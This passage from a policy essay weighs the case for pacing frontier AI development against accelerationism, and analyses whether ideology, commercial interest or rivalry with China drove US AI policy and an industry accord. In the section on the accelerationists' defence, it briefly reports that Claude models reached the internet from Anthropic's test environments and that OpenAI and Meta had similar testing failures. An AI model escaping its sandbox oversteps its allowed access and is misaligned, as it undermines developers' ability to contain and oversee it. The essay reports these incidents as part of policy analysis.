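Pacing also has a defence based on speed rather than caution. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums it up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This adapts the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", which means that people who rush lose more time correcting their mistakes than they gained by rushing.

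Aviation offers an example of how rushing a technology can delay its use. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. American regulators then grounded the model for 20 months. A slower, more careful design process would probably have put more of the aircraft into service sooner.

Suppose that pacing AI development would delay it by one year, while a serious accident would lead governments to shut it down for ten. Pacing then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. If the shutdown would last only two years, pacing would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points. The case for pacing is therefore strongest for people who expect a fierce political reaction to an accident. Accelerationists often complain about public fear of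 technology, so they have more reason than most to expect one.

Accelerationists could reply that a government with the power to slow AI might never give it up, which would make a one-year delay permanent. That is a reason to prefer voluntary or temporary pacing, but voluntary pacing could fail if a rival refuses to slow down. The argument that a restriction could lead to faster progress in the end also appeals only to the part of accelerationism that values speed. Someone who opposes restrictions on principle would not accept one for that reason.

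### Belief, money or China

Ideology is only one possible explanation for Washington's choices. Officials might also have wanted to help American companies make money, or have feared that China would overtake them. The three explanations lead to different predictions about the campaign against state laws and about the accord.

| Explanation | If it drove the campaign against state laws | If it drove the accord |
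|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist belief | Officials would try to remove state rules without replacing them | There would be no new controls, even after incidents |
| Commercial interest | Companies would fund the campaign and accept weak national rules | Companies would make cheap promises that might prevent a law |
| Rivalry with China | Officials would also guard America's lead in advanced chips | Controls would not slow American companies |

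The 2025 attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws fits the view that its supporters believed in accelerationism, because they offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. But Trump's December order exempted state child-safety laws from the national standard it asked for. A politician watching the voters would make that exemption, while a principled opponent of restrictions would have had little reason to. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban is stronger evidence that accelerationist ideas were not widely held in Washington, since more than one senator would otherwise have voted to keep it.

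Rivalry with China explains officials' speeches better than their decisions. Rendall and colleagues' point about American chip exports applies here too, since three days before he signed the December order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its most powerful chips, to Chinese customers. Officials may sincerely believe in the race and still overestimate the danger of falling behind. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and concludes that the country has room to slow down, although he considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computers or getting around export controls. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn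 from and less to steal.

Commercial interest and accelerationist belief, which opposes limits on spreading AI, each account for both the chip sales and the campaign against state laws. The two motives are hard to separate because the same people often have both. Andreessen believes in light regulation, invests in companies that would benefit from it and pays for campaigns to get it. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it opposed the ban on state laws even though those laws apply to it. But it also markets itself to customers and potential employees as the careful company.

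**The accord.** Accelerationist belief is a poor predictor of this decision. A president who had called the danger a hoax agreed two weeks later that companies should submit to outside audits. The most obvious reason for the change is the series of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, which none of the three explanations includes. Commercial interest explains the form the response took once the White House had to act. Six competitors who disagreed about almost everything else could all sign a document with no penalties and no limit on speed. The terms also suited anyone worried about China, because they would not hold American companies back.

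Ideology may have had more influence on how far the policy went. Amodei wanted the accord to lead to legislation, and its text left this open. Sacks presented it as evidence that the companies were already taking responsibility. An administration that shared the companies' interests but had no objection in principle to regulation might have started drafting a bill, especially since some of the companies were asking for one. Verdon's claim is probably partly right, because e/acc gave officials arguments and a few sympathetic colleagues, but companies with a lot of money at stake had wanted much the same policy for their own reasons.

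### The accelerationists' defence

Supporters of light regulation can argue that it worked. The White House claims that repealing Biden's policies began "a new era of innovation", and AI did advance quickly afterwards. Supporters can also deny that light regulation caused the incidents of 2026. According to Mascellino, Anthropic's four cases began when Claude models reached the internet from the company's own test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar failures during testing. These were engineering mistakes, and SB 53 was already in force in California, where all three companies are based. Biden's order would have made companies share test results without requiring them to build better test environments.

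The defence is fairly strong on the incidents, but it also weakens the claim about benefits, because rules too weak to prevent an accident could not have held back much innovation. Congress never overrode state laws, so most of them stayed in force throughout, and progress continued. Amodei attributes the acceleration since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build AI, to which the repeal of a reporting rule contributed little.

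Stronger rules might have worked. If OpenAI's executives did brush aside warnings, an evaluator inside the company who was required to report to the government might have raised the alarm months earlier. Nobody can know whether officials would have acted on it.

Accelerationists have a better case against the pause proposed in 2023. Amodei, now the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, thinks it made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On his view, people were right to resist that pause, but the same reasoning now supports slowing down because researchers can learn a great deal from current models.
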